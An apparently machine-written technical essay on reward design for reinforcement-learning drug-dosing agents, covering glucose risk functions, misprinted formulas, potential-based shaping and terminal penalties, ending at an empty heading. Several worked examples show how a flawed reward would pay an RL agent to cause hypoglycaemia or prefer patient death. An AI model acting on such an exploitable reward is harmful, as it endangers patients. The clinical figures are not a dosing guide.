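The Magni risk is lowest at about 139 and penalises moderate highs far more lightly. A reading of 180 scores 3.5, about the same as one of 107. A healthy reading of 90 scores the same as one of 216.

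Suppose an agent has to choose between two doses for a meal. The smaller one leaves the patient at 200 for three hours. The larger one keeps the patient at 140 for most of that time but at 60 for the last 40 minutes. Adding up the risk of the 36 readings, and ignoring discounting, gives:

| | Smaller dose | Larger dose |
|---|---|---|
| Total Kovatchev risk | 418 | 155 |
| Total Magni risk | 246 | 302 |

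An agent trained on the Kovatchev risk would choose the larger dose and accept the low, while one trained on the Magni risk would choose the smaller dose and leave the patient high for the whole three hours. Most clinicians would probably prefer the smaller dose here, but the Magni risk's leniency toward highs is a drawback when nothing dangerous is about to happen.

That drawback comes from uncertainty. The less certain an agent is of the glucose level it will produce, the more an unequal penalty pushes its aim upward. Suppose the result is equally likely to be 40 mg/dL above the agent's aim or 40 below. Under the Kovatchev risk, aiming at 112 gives an average risk of 5.0, and aiming at 130 lowers it to 3.8, which is close to the minimum. Under the Magni risk, the best aim is about 155. Half the patient's readings would then be 195, outside the target range, whereas an aim of 130 would keep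 every reading between 90 and 170.

Yamagata and colleagues use this effect on purpose. Five neural networks each predict the patient's glucose, and the controller uses the average risk of the five predictions instead of the risk of the average prediction. Where the risk curve bends upward, disagreement between the networks raises the average risk, so the controller avoids doses with uncertain results. But the Kovatchev curve bends upward only to about 310 mg/dL. Above that it begins to level off, and uncertainty slightly lowers the average risk.

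Fox and colleagues chose the Magni risk after trying time in range and distance from a target, and report that it led to less hypoglycaemia. A strong bias against lows is easiest to defend in conditions like theirs, where the agent got no warning of meals and relied on a noisy sensor.

### One formula, several printed versions

A researcher who wants to repeat this work has to copy the formula from a paper, and the papers don't agree. Fox and colleagues print the Magni risk as:

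$$10\left(3.35506\,(\ln g)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)^2$$

In the printed formula, the first constant has an extra 3 and wrongly multiplies only the logarithm instead of the whole difference. Fox and colleagues state that the risk is 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, but the printed formula gives 553 and 1,087. The printed risk is lowest at about 3 mg/dL, so an agent trained on it would be rewarded for lowering glucose toward a lethal level. Their agent can't have been trained this way, since they report a median risk of 4.24, and the printed formula gives about 710 for a healthy reading of 110 mg/dL.

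Moving the bracket fixes most of the problem, but leaving in 3.35506 makes every score 11% too low, including those for readings of 70 and 280, which both come out at 22.3. This doesn't change which policy is best if the risk is the whole reward, but it makes the risk count for less against any term of fixed size, such as a penalty for ending an episode. It also makes one paper's average risk look better than another's for no clinical reason.

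The error also appears in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, which prints 3.35506 and omits a bracket. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* has the correct constant and brackets, which do give 25, but it omits the minus sign that turns a risk into a reward. The rewards in its results are negative, so the sign is presumably missing only from the printed formula. Published code can be more reliable than the printed formulas. The repository *offline glucose* uses 3.5506 and multiplies the whole difference by it.

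The name "Magni" is also ambiguous. In the 2008 conference paper *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes*, Magni, Raimondo and colleagues use the same form of equation with the constants 24.7159, 0.3043 and 1.6156. With these constants, the risk is lowest at a glucose of about 126 and is 7.6 at 180, more than twice the usual Magni score at that level.

Published versions of the Kovatchev risk have milder problems. Yamagata and colleagues print its multiplier as 15.09, which is 10 × 1.509. The correct value is 10 × 1.509², or 22.77, as *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* gives it. The misprinted multiplier makes every score a third too small but doesn't change the shape of the curve. Several papers also write "log" for the natural logarithm. Someone who used base 10 would get a risk that keeps falling as glucose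 rises throughout the survivable range.

A researcher can easily catch these mistakes before training by calculating the risk at two readings with known scores. The Magni function should give 25 at both 70 and 280, and the Kovatchev function should give a little under 8 at both 70 and 180.

### A cost built from tiers

Kwon and colleagues built their own cost from the clinical thresholds. When glucose is steady, the cost of a reading has four parts, and each is zero until glucose crosses its threshold:

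| Glucose | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | 3 × (70 − g)/20 |
| Below 54 | 10 × ((54 − g)/20)² |
| Above 180 | 1 × (g − 180)/50 |
| Above 250 | 4 × ((g − 250)/50)² |

The formula penalises each mg/dL below 70 by 0.15 and each mg/dL above 180 by 0.02, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. The weights (3 and 1, and 10 and 4) are only about three times as large for lows as for highs, but the formula also divides the distance by 20 on the low side and by 50 on the high side.

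At a reading of 50, the first part of the penalty is 3 × 20/20 = 3 and the second is 10 × (4/20)² = 0.4, for a total of 3.4. At 300, the third part is 120/50 = 2.4 and the fourth is 4 × (50/50)² = 4, for a total of 6.4. The penalty for the high reading is almost twice that for the low one, even though a reading of 50 needs immediate treatment. This is because glucose can rise much further above the range than it can fall below it, and the squared term grows quickly over that distance. Deeper lows do receive a larger penalty than the reading of 300, with a total of 9.4 at a reading of 40.

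Two further terms depend on how fast glucose is changing, and they penalise lows even less relative to highs. At a rate of change of 5 in the formula's units, glucose rising at 300 adds 10.5 to the penalty, while glucose falling at 50 adds 0.3.

Kwon and colleagues describe the cost as penalizing lows more strongly than highs, which is true per mg/dL but not for many plausible pairs of readings. The cost affects training in two ways. The algorithms add 35% of it to a running total at every step and try to keep that total under a limit. It also feeds the main part of the reward, which is the difference in predicted cost over two hours between acting and doing nothing. For a correction dose, this part of the reward therefore depends directly on how the predicted fall in the cost of a high compares with the predicted rise in the cost of a low.

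Cai and colleagues avoid a fixed ratio between lows and highs. Their controller, which chooses mealtime doses by optimization rather than reinforcement learning, penalizes the square of the distance from a target. The weight on a reading that is a distance d below the target, relative to one above it, is:

$$c_2 + \frac{c_1}{1 + e^{\alpha(\beta - d)}}$$

The ratio rises from about c₂ for small dips to a maximum of c₁ + c₂ for deep ones. α and β set how fast and where it rises. This lets the controller react mildly to glucose slightly below target and strongly to a real low.

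### What fixes the ratio?

One way to compare these formulas is to find the high reading that each one scores the same as a given low. The table includes *GUIDE*'s glucose reward and the GRADE formula, which *Four-Point Preprandial Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose for the Assessment of Glycemic Control* describes for judging glucose records.

| Formula | Best glucose (mg/dL) | High equal to 70 | High equal to 50 | High equal to 40 |
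|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovatchev risk | 112 | 180 | 250 | 311 |
| Magni risk | 139 | 280 | 400 | 509 |
| Kwon and colleagues' cost | 70 to 180 | 180 | 280 | 315 |
| *GUIDE*'s glucose reward | 125 | 180 | 250 | 285 |
| GRADE | 90 | 117 | 216 | 432 |

GRADE and Magni disagree widely about how bad lows are relative to highs. A reading of 50 is as bad as 216 under GRADE and as bad as 400 under Magni. GRADE even rates 180 as about five times worse than 70. It is a tool for reviewing records and was not designed to train an agent, but it is still an expert attempt to put highs and lows on one scale.

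According to *Diabetes Technology*, the average Kovatchev risk over a patient's low readings typically explained 40 to 55% of the variation in significant hypoglycaemia over the next three to six months. This is good support for using the low side of the Kovatchev curve as a warning sign, but it doesn't show how many hours at 250 should count the same as one hour at 50, because the prediction doesn't use the high side.

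Kwon and colleagues cite clinical literature for their thresholds and for the greater danger of lows, but give no source for the weights. They check that policies with higher rewards also have more time in range, but they trained all those policies with the same weights, so the check can't show whether other weights would have been better. Fox and colleagues found less hypoglycaemia under the Magni risk, which is closer to a real test, but they compared whole reward functions with different shapes. Reducing lows also isn't enough to justify a ratio, because a policy that gave almost no insulin would reduce them further.

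To measure the ratio, researchers would need to express the harm of an hour at 50 and an hour at 250 in the same unit, such as expected loss of healthy life. None of these papers attempts this. The ratio would also vary between patients, since a low is more dangerous for someone who lives alone and no longer feels the warning symptoms. Penalising lows more than highs is well founded in insulin dosing, but designers set the size of the difference by judgment.

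### When the drug changes, so does the dangerous side

An insulin overdose causes a low reading, while a heparin overdose causes a high one. Reusing an insulin reward that penalises lows more heavily would therefore encourage heparin doses that risk bleeding.

Some drugs need different treatment for different measurements. Polycythaemia vera is a blood cancer in which the bone marrow makes too many blood cells, and givinostat is an experimental drug that suppresses them. De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025), in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to choose its dose every 28 days in simulated patients. They tracked three measurements:

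| Measurement | Target | Severe toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Platelets (billions per litre) | 150 to 400 | Below 75 |
| White blood cells (billions per litre) | 4 to 10 | Below 3 |
| Haematocrit (red cells' share of the blood) | Below 45% | None defined |

High counts mean the drug isn't working. Low platelets or white cells mean it is suppressing the marrow, which puts the patient at risk of bleeding or infection. Haematocrit has only an upper limit.

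Each of the three measurements contributes up to 22 points per cycle: 10 for its level at the end, 7 for the share of days in range and 5 for a good trend. The maximum reward is therefore 66. If platelets or white cells are in the severe range at the end of the cycle, the whole reward is 0.

De Carlo and colleagues first trained one agent for a varied population of 98 virtual patients. With the zero rule, the agent chose doses that were too low, and fewer patients reached the target on all three measurements. So they removed the rule and let the platelet and white-cell scores decline gradually. The agent could then earn 44 points, two thirds of the maximum, from the other two measurements even when a patient's platelets were dangerously low.

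The response rate improved, but the agent still earned so many points for a patient with severe toxicity that it gained little by avoiding it. On ten new virtual populations, 77% of patients reached all three targets and 40% had severe toxicity, compared with 83% and 14% under the protocol planned for the drug's clinical trial. The agent often started patients on 150 or 200 mg a day, while the protocol starts everyone on 100 mg.

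They then restored the zero rule and trained a separate agent for each patient. On the original 98 patients, 93% reached all three targets and none had severe toxicity. Each agent trained on an exact model of the patient it later treated, so the reward alone does not explain this result. The agent could find out in simulation which dose that patient tolerated. The population agent had to choose a starting dose without knowing this, and under the zero rule a low dose was the safe guess.

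A floor of zero deters an agent only by taking away the reward it would otherwise have earned. Suppose a cautious dose earns 20 points for certain, and a higher dose earns 60 unless it causes severe toxicity. With a floor of zero, the higher dose has the better average as long as the chance of toxicity is below 67%. If toxicity scores −60 instead, the limit is 33%, and at −600 it is 6%. If the patient is already doing well and the cautious dose earns 50 points, the limit is 17% even with a floor of zero. The floor therefore deters least when a patient's treatment is failing, and a negative penalty is the simplest way to strengthen the deterrent.

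A floor also gives every dangerous reading the same reward, so platelet counts of 74 and 20 both earn 0. Its effect depends on the rest of the scale. Zero is the worst possible reward for givinostat, but in a design like Fox and colleagues', where ordinary readings score below zero, a zero for a dangerous reading would be the best score the agent could get.

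## When does shaping leave the best policy unchanged, and when does it replace the goal?

Designers choose the weights in a dosing reward largely by judgment, so it would help to know which additions to a reward are harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one kind of extra reward never changes which policy is best.

The designer first picks a *potential*, Φ, which is a function that gives every state a number, usually higher for better states. At each step the agent then receives its ordinary reward plus:

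$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s is the state before the dose and s′ is the state after it. The extra reward is the change in potential, with the new value discounted by one step. Any Φ leaves the best policy unchanged, even a badly chosen one. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. Other additions can still be harmless in a particular task, but they are not guaranteed to be harmless in general.

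### Why the extra rewards cancel

Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to:

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \gamma^2\left[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\right] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. After N steps the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If treatment continues indefinitely, the first term shrinks to zero and leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the patient's starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

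Suppose Φ is minus the Magni risk and γ is 0.99. The risk is 37.7 at a glucose of 60 mg/dL and 9.9 at 90.

- Moving from 60 to 90 earns 0.99 × (−9.9) + 37.7, or about +27.9.
- Moving from 90 to 60 earns 0.99 × (−37.7) + 9.9, or about −27.4.

With the second move discounted by one step, the round trip earns about 0.75. The agent would earn exactly the same by staying at 60 for both steps. Real glucose doesn't move 30 mg/dL in five minutes, but the values in between cancel the same way.

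If a patient starts at 90, the agent earns the same total discounted shaping reward, 9.9, whether the patient stays at 90 forever or falls to 60 and stays there. The agent earns more per step at 60 (0.38) than at 90 (0.10), which looks like a bonus for hypoglycaemia, but it loses 27.4 when the patient falls, and the extra reward at 60 only makes up for that loss.

A designer who leaves the discount factor out of the formula and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) in effect adds a penalty of 1% of the Magni risk at every step, which slightly changes the goal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) lists this omission among the reasons its generated rewards are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

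### A bonus that can be earned again and again

Now suppose the agent receives 1 for each step in range, plus a bonus of 10 whenever glucose climbs back above 70. The agent loses four in-range rewards during a 20-minute dip below 70 but gains 10 when it ends, so the best policy includes regular lows. Limiting the bonus to once a day would stop the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but one low a day would still increase its total reward.

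The potential-based version sets Φ to 10 inside the range and 0 outside. The shaping reward is then +9.9 for returning to the range, −10 for leaving it, and −0.1 for each step spent inside. The agent can't gain by leaving and coming back, because it loses 10 before it receives the 9.9.

In a well-known earlier case of this mistake, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on the theorem) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding toward a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

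Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the effect in small grid mazes. They gave agents a bonus for every step that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. The agents didn't learn the task in any of the 20 runs, and after training they went in loops in nearly every test. When the same distance was used as a potential, agents learned the task in 17 of 20 runs.

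### What happens when the episode ends

The proof assumes that the last term, γᴺΦ(s_N), either goes to zero or is the same for every policy. Neither is guaranteed when an episode terminates, because the agent's actions determine where and when it ends.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how shaping can change the best policy, using a choice between two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent should choose the first, but with a discount factor γ of 0.99, shaping makes the first worth about 110 and the second 990, so it chooses the second. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. Cancelling the last shaping reward instead isn't enough, because the same imbalance can occur one step earlier.

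In a dosing simulator that terminates below 10 mg/dL, the Magni risk at a final reading of 9 is about 438. If the code uses −438 as the final potential, the shaping contains a hidden terminal penalty of about 433. The designer never chose this penalty and could easily reverse it by accident. Adding 500 to every potential, perhaps to keep them positive, turns the penalty into a hidden reward of about 62 for letting the patient die.

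Setting the final potential to zero protects the best policy, but when the other potentials are negative, it can give a fatal step a larger shaping reward than a recovery. At a glucose of 15, where the risk is 282, a fatal drop receives +282 in shaping, while a recovery to 20 receives only +73. The shaping totals are still equal over a whole episode, so shaping never makes death the better choice, but an agent early in training may not have learned this yet.

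Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw this happen in a maze where stepping into lava ended the episode. Early in training, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping. In a simulator, those deaths only waste time, but an agent learning on real patients would endanger them even with a mathematically correct potential.

Even with this guarantee, shaping may not help. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for some common learning methods, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as giving the agent Φ as its initial estimate of how good each state is. Shaping therefore saves time when Φ is a good estimate, but otherwise the agent has to unlearn it. In the lava maze, the straight-line potential gave no clear benefit, while one based on the shortest safe path sped up learning.

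Grześ would also set the potential to zero when an episode ends because time runs out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep it, arguing that the agent in their maze could have continued and that discounting leaves only about 4% of the final potential (0.99^324 ≈ 0.04). With *GUIDE*'s 24 hourly steps and γ of 0.98, about 62% would remain, so the choice would matter much more.

### Most dosing rewards set the goal

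The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves an existing goal, but in dosing there usually isn't one. Beolet and colleagues point out that glucose control has no predefined reward function, and that the designer's choice of one entirely determines the agent's behaviour. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023) makes the same point about the free Python simulator and supplies its own "zone reward", without which the agent would have nothing to learn from. The agent gets +10 for a glucose of 100 to 150, and −100 if glucose goes below 70 or above 200, which ends the episode. Readings outside the zone that drift further away get −1, and every dose is penalised by 0.1 times its square.

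In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) therefore distinguishes adding to a task's reward from replacing it, and applies the theorem only to additions. Much of what dosing papers call reward shaping is reward design by this standard, because it replaces the task's reward.

If the final potential is handled correctly, a potential-based term gives every policy the same total from the same starting point. If two courses of treatment get different totals from that point, the term is part of the goal. The table compares three uses of the Magni risk for a patient who starts at 90, with γ = 0.99 and an episode that never ends.

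| What glucose does | Minus the risk, as a reward | Minus the risk, as a potential | One-way bonus for any fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 90 | −994 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Drops to 60 and stays there | −3,774 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Alternates between 60 and 90 | −2,391 | 9.9 | 1,383 |

The formula strongly favors staying at 90 when it is used as a reward, as in Fox and colleagues' design, but it favors no behavior over any other when used as a potential. The one-way bonus favors the worst kind of instability.

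Target-range scores change the goal because they give more reward the longer a patient spends in range. Asymmetric penalties also change it, so the Kovatchev and Magni risk functions could favor different doses for the same meal. A terminal penalty changes the goal too, because it lowers the return only of policies that sometimes reach the limit.

Changing the goal isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a designer adds a glucose potential to the sepsis reward of +100 for survival at 90 days and −100 for death. A well-chosen potential would speed up learning, but survival would remain the only goal, so a dangerous glucose low that the patient survived wouldn't count against the policy. Most designers want that low to count in its own right, so they need a reward that changes the goal. They then have to justify its weights on clinical grounds, because the theorem gives no basis for choosing them.

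### A reward for reducing predicted risk

Kwon and colleagues use a reward that looks much closer to a potential. Their agent recommends both insulin and meals. The main part of the reward, which they call delta-risk, is the predicted two-hour cost of doing nothing minus that of the proposed action, summed over 24 readings:

$$R_\Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{24}\left[C\!\left(g_k^{\text{no action}}\right) - C\!\left(g_k^{\text{action}}\right)\right]$$

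The comparison avoids penalizing the agent for a rise in glucose that it could no longer prevent, but it also scores doing nothing as zero, whether glucose is 110 or 300. Kwon and colleagues make up for this with separate terms, including a bonus for inaction when glucose is in range and a penalty for inaction above 180. They also add a terminal penalty, and all of these terms help set the goal.

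To see whether delta-risk itself does, let Φ(s) be minus the total cost forecast over the next two hours if the agent does nothing. Suppose also that the forecasts are exact. After one step, the two-hour window has moved forward by five minutes, so it has lost its first reading and gained a new one at the end. The reward can then be rewritten as:

$$R_\Delta = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) - C(g_1) + C(g_{25})$$

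The two costs at the end are calculated on the path that follows the action. The difference in Φ is the potential-based part, except that it lacks the discount factor γ. The term −C(g₁) is an ordinary penalty for risk at the next reading. The last term is stranger, because it *rewards* the agent for risk forecast for five minutes after the window closes.

Suppose a patient's glucose is steady at 150 mg/dL at noon and the patient needs no insulin. The agent gives a dose that lowers glucose by 2 mg/dL every five minutes for four hours, to 102 at two o'clock and 54 at four. The noon forecast stops at two o'clock, so it contains no lows and the dose incurs almost no penalty. The two o'clock forecast contains eight readings below 70, with a total penalty of 10.8. The agent then recommends a snack that prevents these lows, and it receives a reward of 10.8 even though its own dose would have caused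 them.

The penalties for the dose and snack are only a few hundredths of a point. Leaving a patient alone between 90 and 140 earns 0.2 per step, so the detour earns about as much as four and a half hours of doing that. The limits of eight doses and seven meals a day would restrict how often the agent could take the detour, but it would still increase the total reward.

Kwon and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and their forecasts are only approximate, so their agents may never have found it. But their check that higher rewards go with more time in range would be unlikely to reveal it, because this patient takes unnecessary insulin and food without ever leaving the range.

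A designer could keep the benefit of the forecast and remove the incentive by using γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping term and a plain penalty for current risk as the goal. The noon dose would then earn nothing until the forecast showed a low. At that point the agent would lose reward, and the snack would only regain what it had lost.

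## Why does ending an episode need its own penalty, and how large must it be?

When an episode terminates, the agent stops collecting rewards, so its return is the same as if every later reward were zero. When the reward is minus the Magni risk, as in Fox and colleagues' design, zero is the best possible reward. Without a correction, the agent therefore earns as much after a patient dies as it would by keeping the patient at the ideal glucose of 139 mg/dL forever.

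The agent does lose some reward before the patient dies. Suppose glucose falls steadily from 140 to 10 over two hours. The sensor's lowest reading is 40, so the measured risk stops rising there, and the agent loses about 730 over the whole fall. If it instead keeps the patient alive at an average risk of c, it loses c/(1 − γ), which is 100c when γ is 0.99. The two losses are equal when c is about 7.3. If the agent can't keep the average risk below that, it gets a higher return by killing the patient.

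Without meal announcements, Fox and colleagues' trained agents had a median risk of 6.50, below that line, while the standard comparison controller had 8.86, above it. An untrained agent does far worse than either, so early in training a lethal overdose may be the easiest way for it to increase its total reward. Fox and colleagues therefore subtract 100,000 from the reward when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000 mg/dL. This change cut catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2% of runs in six of their virtual patients.

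### Running out of time is different

Most simulated episodes end because the clock runs out, and the code has to treat that differently from termination. Many learning algorithms, including the one Fox and colleagues used, keep an estimate V of the return from each state. After each step they move the estimate for the old state toward a target:

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

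When an episode reaches its time limit, the patient is still alive and still has glucose to control, so the second line applies. Using the first line by mistake leaves out all rewards after that step. For a patient with a steady risk of 5, the target at the last step would be −5 instead of the correct −500. Fox and colleagues' agent sees four hours of glucose and insulin but no clock, so with this mistake it would receive both targets for states that look the same.

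The mistake also makes late doses look safer than they are. If the agent gives too much insulin an hour before the time limit, most of the resulting low blood sugar occurs after the episode ends and isn't counted against the dose. Fox and colleagues trained in blocks of 20 simulated days and found that using blocks that were too short could lead to dangerous policies. Mishandled time limits would have this effect, but another possible reason is that short blocks contain fewer rare events to learn from.

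Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as when a model doses insulin only for the first 24 hours after surgery. The agent's input then needs to include the time left, and the final reward should account for any insulin still active, since it will keep lowering the patient's blood glucose after the episode ends.

### A penalty that outweighs any future

To remove the incentive completely, the designer can make termination cost more than the worst possible continuation. If the highest risk the agent can ever receive is c, the worst continuation has that risk at every step:

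$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With a terminal penalty above this amount, death scores worse than the most dangerous reading repeated forever. The minimum penalty depends on which glucose value is used in the reward. Fox and colleagues calculate the reward from the sensor reading, which stays between 40 and 400. The highest risk is then 84.3, at a reading of 40, so the penalty has to exceed about 8,400. If the reward used the simulator's true glucose instead, the risk could reach 402 just before the episode ends at 10, and the penalty would have to exceed about 40,200. Their penalty of 100,000 is large enough in both cases.

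This calculation assumes that the agent receives the penalty immediately. With insulin, the fatal decision comes hours before the fatal reading, and discounting shrinks the penalty in between. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out how this delay changes the required penalty size. Their analysis centres on the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which the controller can still avoid failure. A simulated patient with a normal glucose of 120 and a massive insulin dose under the skin may already be outside it, because no later decision by the pump can prevent death if nobody in the simulation gives sugar.

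They proved that a finite penalty is always enough if there is an upper limit on the time between leaving the kernel and failing. Above that size, every optimal policy avoids failure whenever it can, and it is also the best of the policies that do so. Call the time limit T, in steps. For rewards between −c and 0, their formula gives a sufficient penalty of:

$$P > \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left(\frac{c}{1-\gamma} + \frac{c}{\gamma}\right)$$

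The first term in the brackets is again the worst continuation, and the second is a small correction for the step on which the patient leaves the kernel. The factor in front undoes the discounting. If T is four hours, or 48 steps, this factor raises the required penalty for Fox and colleagues' reward to about 13,800 with sensor readings, or 65,800 with true glucose, and their penalty is still large enough in both cases.

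The discount factor γ has two opposing effects on how large the penalty must be. A low γ gives future rewards little weight, so a smaller penalty can outweigh the worst continuation, but the penalty is also heavily discounted at the decision that caused it. With a high γ, the penalty keeps almost all of its value at that decision, but it must be larger because ending the episode lets the agent avoid much more future negative reward. The table uses sensor readings and a four-hour delay.

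| γ | Worst continuation | Sufficient penalty | What 100,000 is worth 3 hours ahead | What 100,000 is worth a day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 843 | 147,000 | 2,250 | Almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 8,430 | 13,800 | 69,600 | 5,530 |
| 0.999 | 84,300 | 88,500 | 96,500 | 75,000 |

The required penalty is lowest at intermediate values of the discount factor γ, and Massiani and colleagues found the same pattern in a worked example with a robot on a shelf. So it makes sense that Fox and colleagues chose γ and the penalty together by experiment.

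The size of the penalty needed also depends on the ordinary rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the only reward was +1 for reaching the right orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they instead subtracted 1 for moving too fast and a further amount for using the thruster, the penalty had to be at least 136. Negative rewards in safe states lower the return from staying safe, so the penalty must be large enough to make failing worse. Glucose rewards based on a risk score are negative in nearly every safe state, so the size of the penalty matters there.

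A designer can also shorten the delay by ending the episode sooner. Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the first state from which failure is unavoidable. For insulin, that would mean ending the episode at a glucose level of 40 instead of 10. But people can recover from 40, and an agent whose episodes always stop there never practises bringing a patient back. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) calls this problem limited state visitation. It proposes ending episodes at safety violations as an equivalent way to solve a constrained problem, then adds models that use context to compensate for the unvisited states. The equivalence can hold only if the penalty for ending is large enough, because with negative rewards and no penalty, the agent would seek out the violation.

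### The risk that the agent will still take

A large enough penalty removes the agent's incentive to end the episode, but the agent can still accept some risk of a disaster if the rest of the return improves enough. Meals and sensor errors are random, so most dosing decisions change the probability of a disaster rather than determine whether one happens.

Fox and colleagues' agents had a median risk of 6.50 without meal announcements and 4.24 with them, a difference of 2.26 per step. Suppose an agent could get the same improvement for good by taking a single gamble. The improvement is worth 2.26/0.01, or 226. With a penalty of 100,000, the agent gains on average as long as the chance of immediate termination is below about 0.2%:

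$$\frac{226}{100{,}000} = 0.00226$$

If termination would come a day (288 steps) later, discounting shrinks the penalty by a factor of about 18, and the agent would accept about a 4% chance of termination. Rapid-acting insulin does most of its harm within a few hours, so this discounting matters less for an insulin pump than for a drug whose effects build up over days.

If the better control brings a small risk at every step instead of a single gamble, the agent gains 2.26 per step and loses, on average, 100,000 times the chance of termination on that step. It therefore breaks even when that chance is about 0.0023%. At 288 steps a day, patients facing that risk would die after about five months on average, and the extra reward would still offset the penalty.

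This figure is an upper limit set by the reward, not a forecast. Such a trade may not be available in practice, and Fox and colleagues' trained agents failed far less often. Still, it shows that a penalty that looks enormous can give little protection. To make the agent refuse the same trade at one death per 10,000 patient-years, the penalty would have to be about 2.4 billion.

Massiani and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help here because they assume a system with no randomness and an acceptable risk of zero. They also explain why a penalty is a poor tool for allowing a small amount of risk. In their example, a controller chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one that earns a reward and then leads to failure. The permitted level of risk lets it take the risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the best policy always takes the risky action, and with a penalty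 above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions earns the same return, so no penalty makes the permitted policy the single best one.

A different theorem does allow for randomness. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of a bad ending as low as possible, whatever that costs in reward. For tasks without discounting that must eventually end, they give the reward for a bad ending as:

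$$\bar{R}_{\text{min}} = \min\left\{R_{\text{min}},\ (R_{\text{min}} - R_{\text{max}})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. The *diameter*, D, is the longest expected length of an episode under any policy that eventually ends it. The *controllability*, C, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. It is the smallest difference found when every pair of different policies is compared at the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most. C is 1 when outcomes are deterministic and a safe ending can be reached, and it falls toward 0 as outcomes depend more on chance and less on the agent's actions.

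Consider, roughly, a one-day glucose episode of 288 steps with risks up to 84.3, where reaching midnight counts as a safe ending. If C is 1, the penalty has to exceed about 24,300. If two policies might differ by only one percentage point in their chance of killing the patient, C is 0.01 and the penalty rises to 2.4 million. Insulin doses are continuous, so a designer can always find two policies that differ by a hundredth of a unit and have almost the same chance of killing the patient. C then approaches zero and the required penalty grows without limit. No finite penalty is large enough for every case because, under this definition of safety, no improvement in glucose can justify even the smallest extra chance of death.

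A milder penalty than the one Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose can still leave the best policy safe, although they state that it cannot. Suppose the agent makes one decision, between a safe ending that earns 1 and an unsafe ending that earns 0. Their formula gives −1 for the unsafe ending, but the agent already prefers the safe one without that penalty. The formula is more useful as a worst-case figure for a designer who knows the range of the rewards but not how they combine.

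D and C are hard to measure, so their algorithm instead sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far for any state. Each accidental failure can push the lowest estimate down, which raises the penalty for the next one. In a simulated task with obstacles, a robot trained this way had far fewer collisions than with two algorithms that limit a separate cost, but it also collected less reward and its policies were very risk-averse. A dosing agent trained this way might well avoid fatal glucose lows but leave patients with high glucose all day.

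### Adding a constant to every reward

A designer can reward the agent for continuing an episode instead of penalising the end of the episode. When Fox and colleagues adapted a trained agent to a new patient, they removed the terminal penalty and added 100 to every reward. With sensor readings, the risk never exceeds 84.3, so every reward became positive and ending the episode could only reduce the agent's total reward.

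The constant is a terminal penalty in another form. If an episode terminates after N steps, a constant K adds this much to the return:

$$K + \gamma K + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}K = \frac{K}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^{N}\,\frac{K}{1-\gamma}$$

The first part is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The second equals the loss from a terminal penalty of K/(1 − γ) applied at step N. Adding 100 to each reward with γ at 0.99 is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 10,000, a tenth of the one it replaced. This is more than the 8,400 needed when death is immediate but less than the 13,800 that guarantees safety with a four-hour delay. The agent would also accept ten times as much risk for the same improvement in control.

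Fox and colleagues thought the weaker deterrent was acceptable because the agent started from an already stable policy. They also found that returns became more consistent during training. A constant spreads the deterrent over thousands of ordinary steps, whereas a terminal penalty is rare and applied all at once. An algorithm that learns from averages works better with the constant.

A constant positive reward at every step has a drawback in treatments that are supposed to end. If a sedation episode finishes when the patient is well enough to wake up, the reward gives the agent an incentive to keep the patient asleep.

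### The same penalty on two scales

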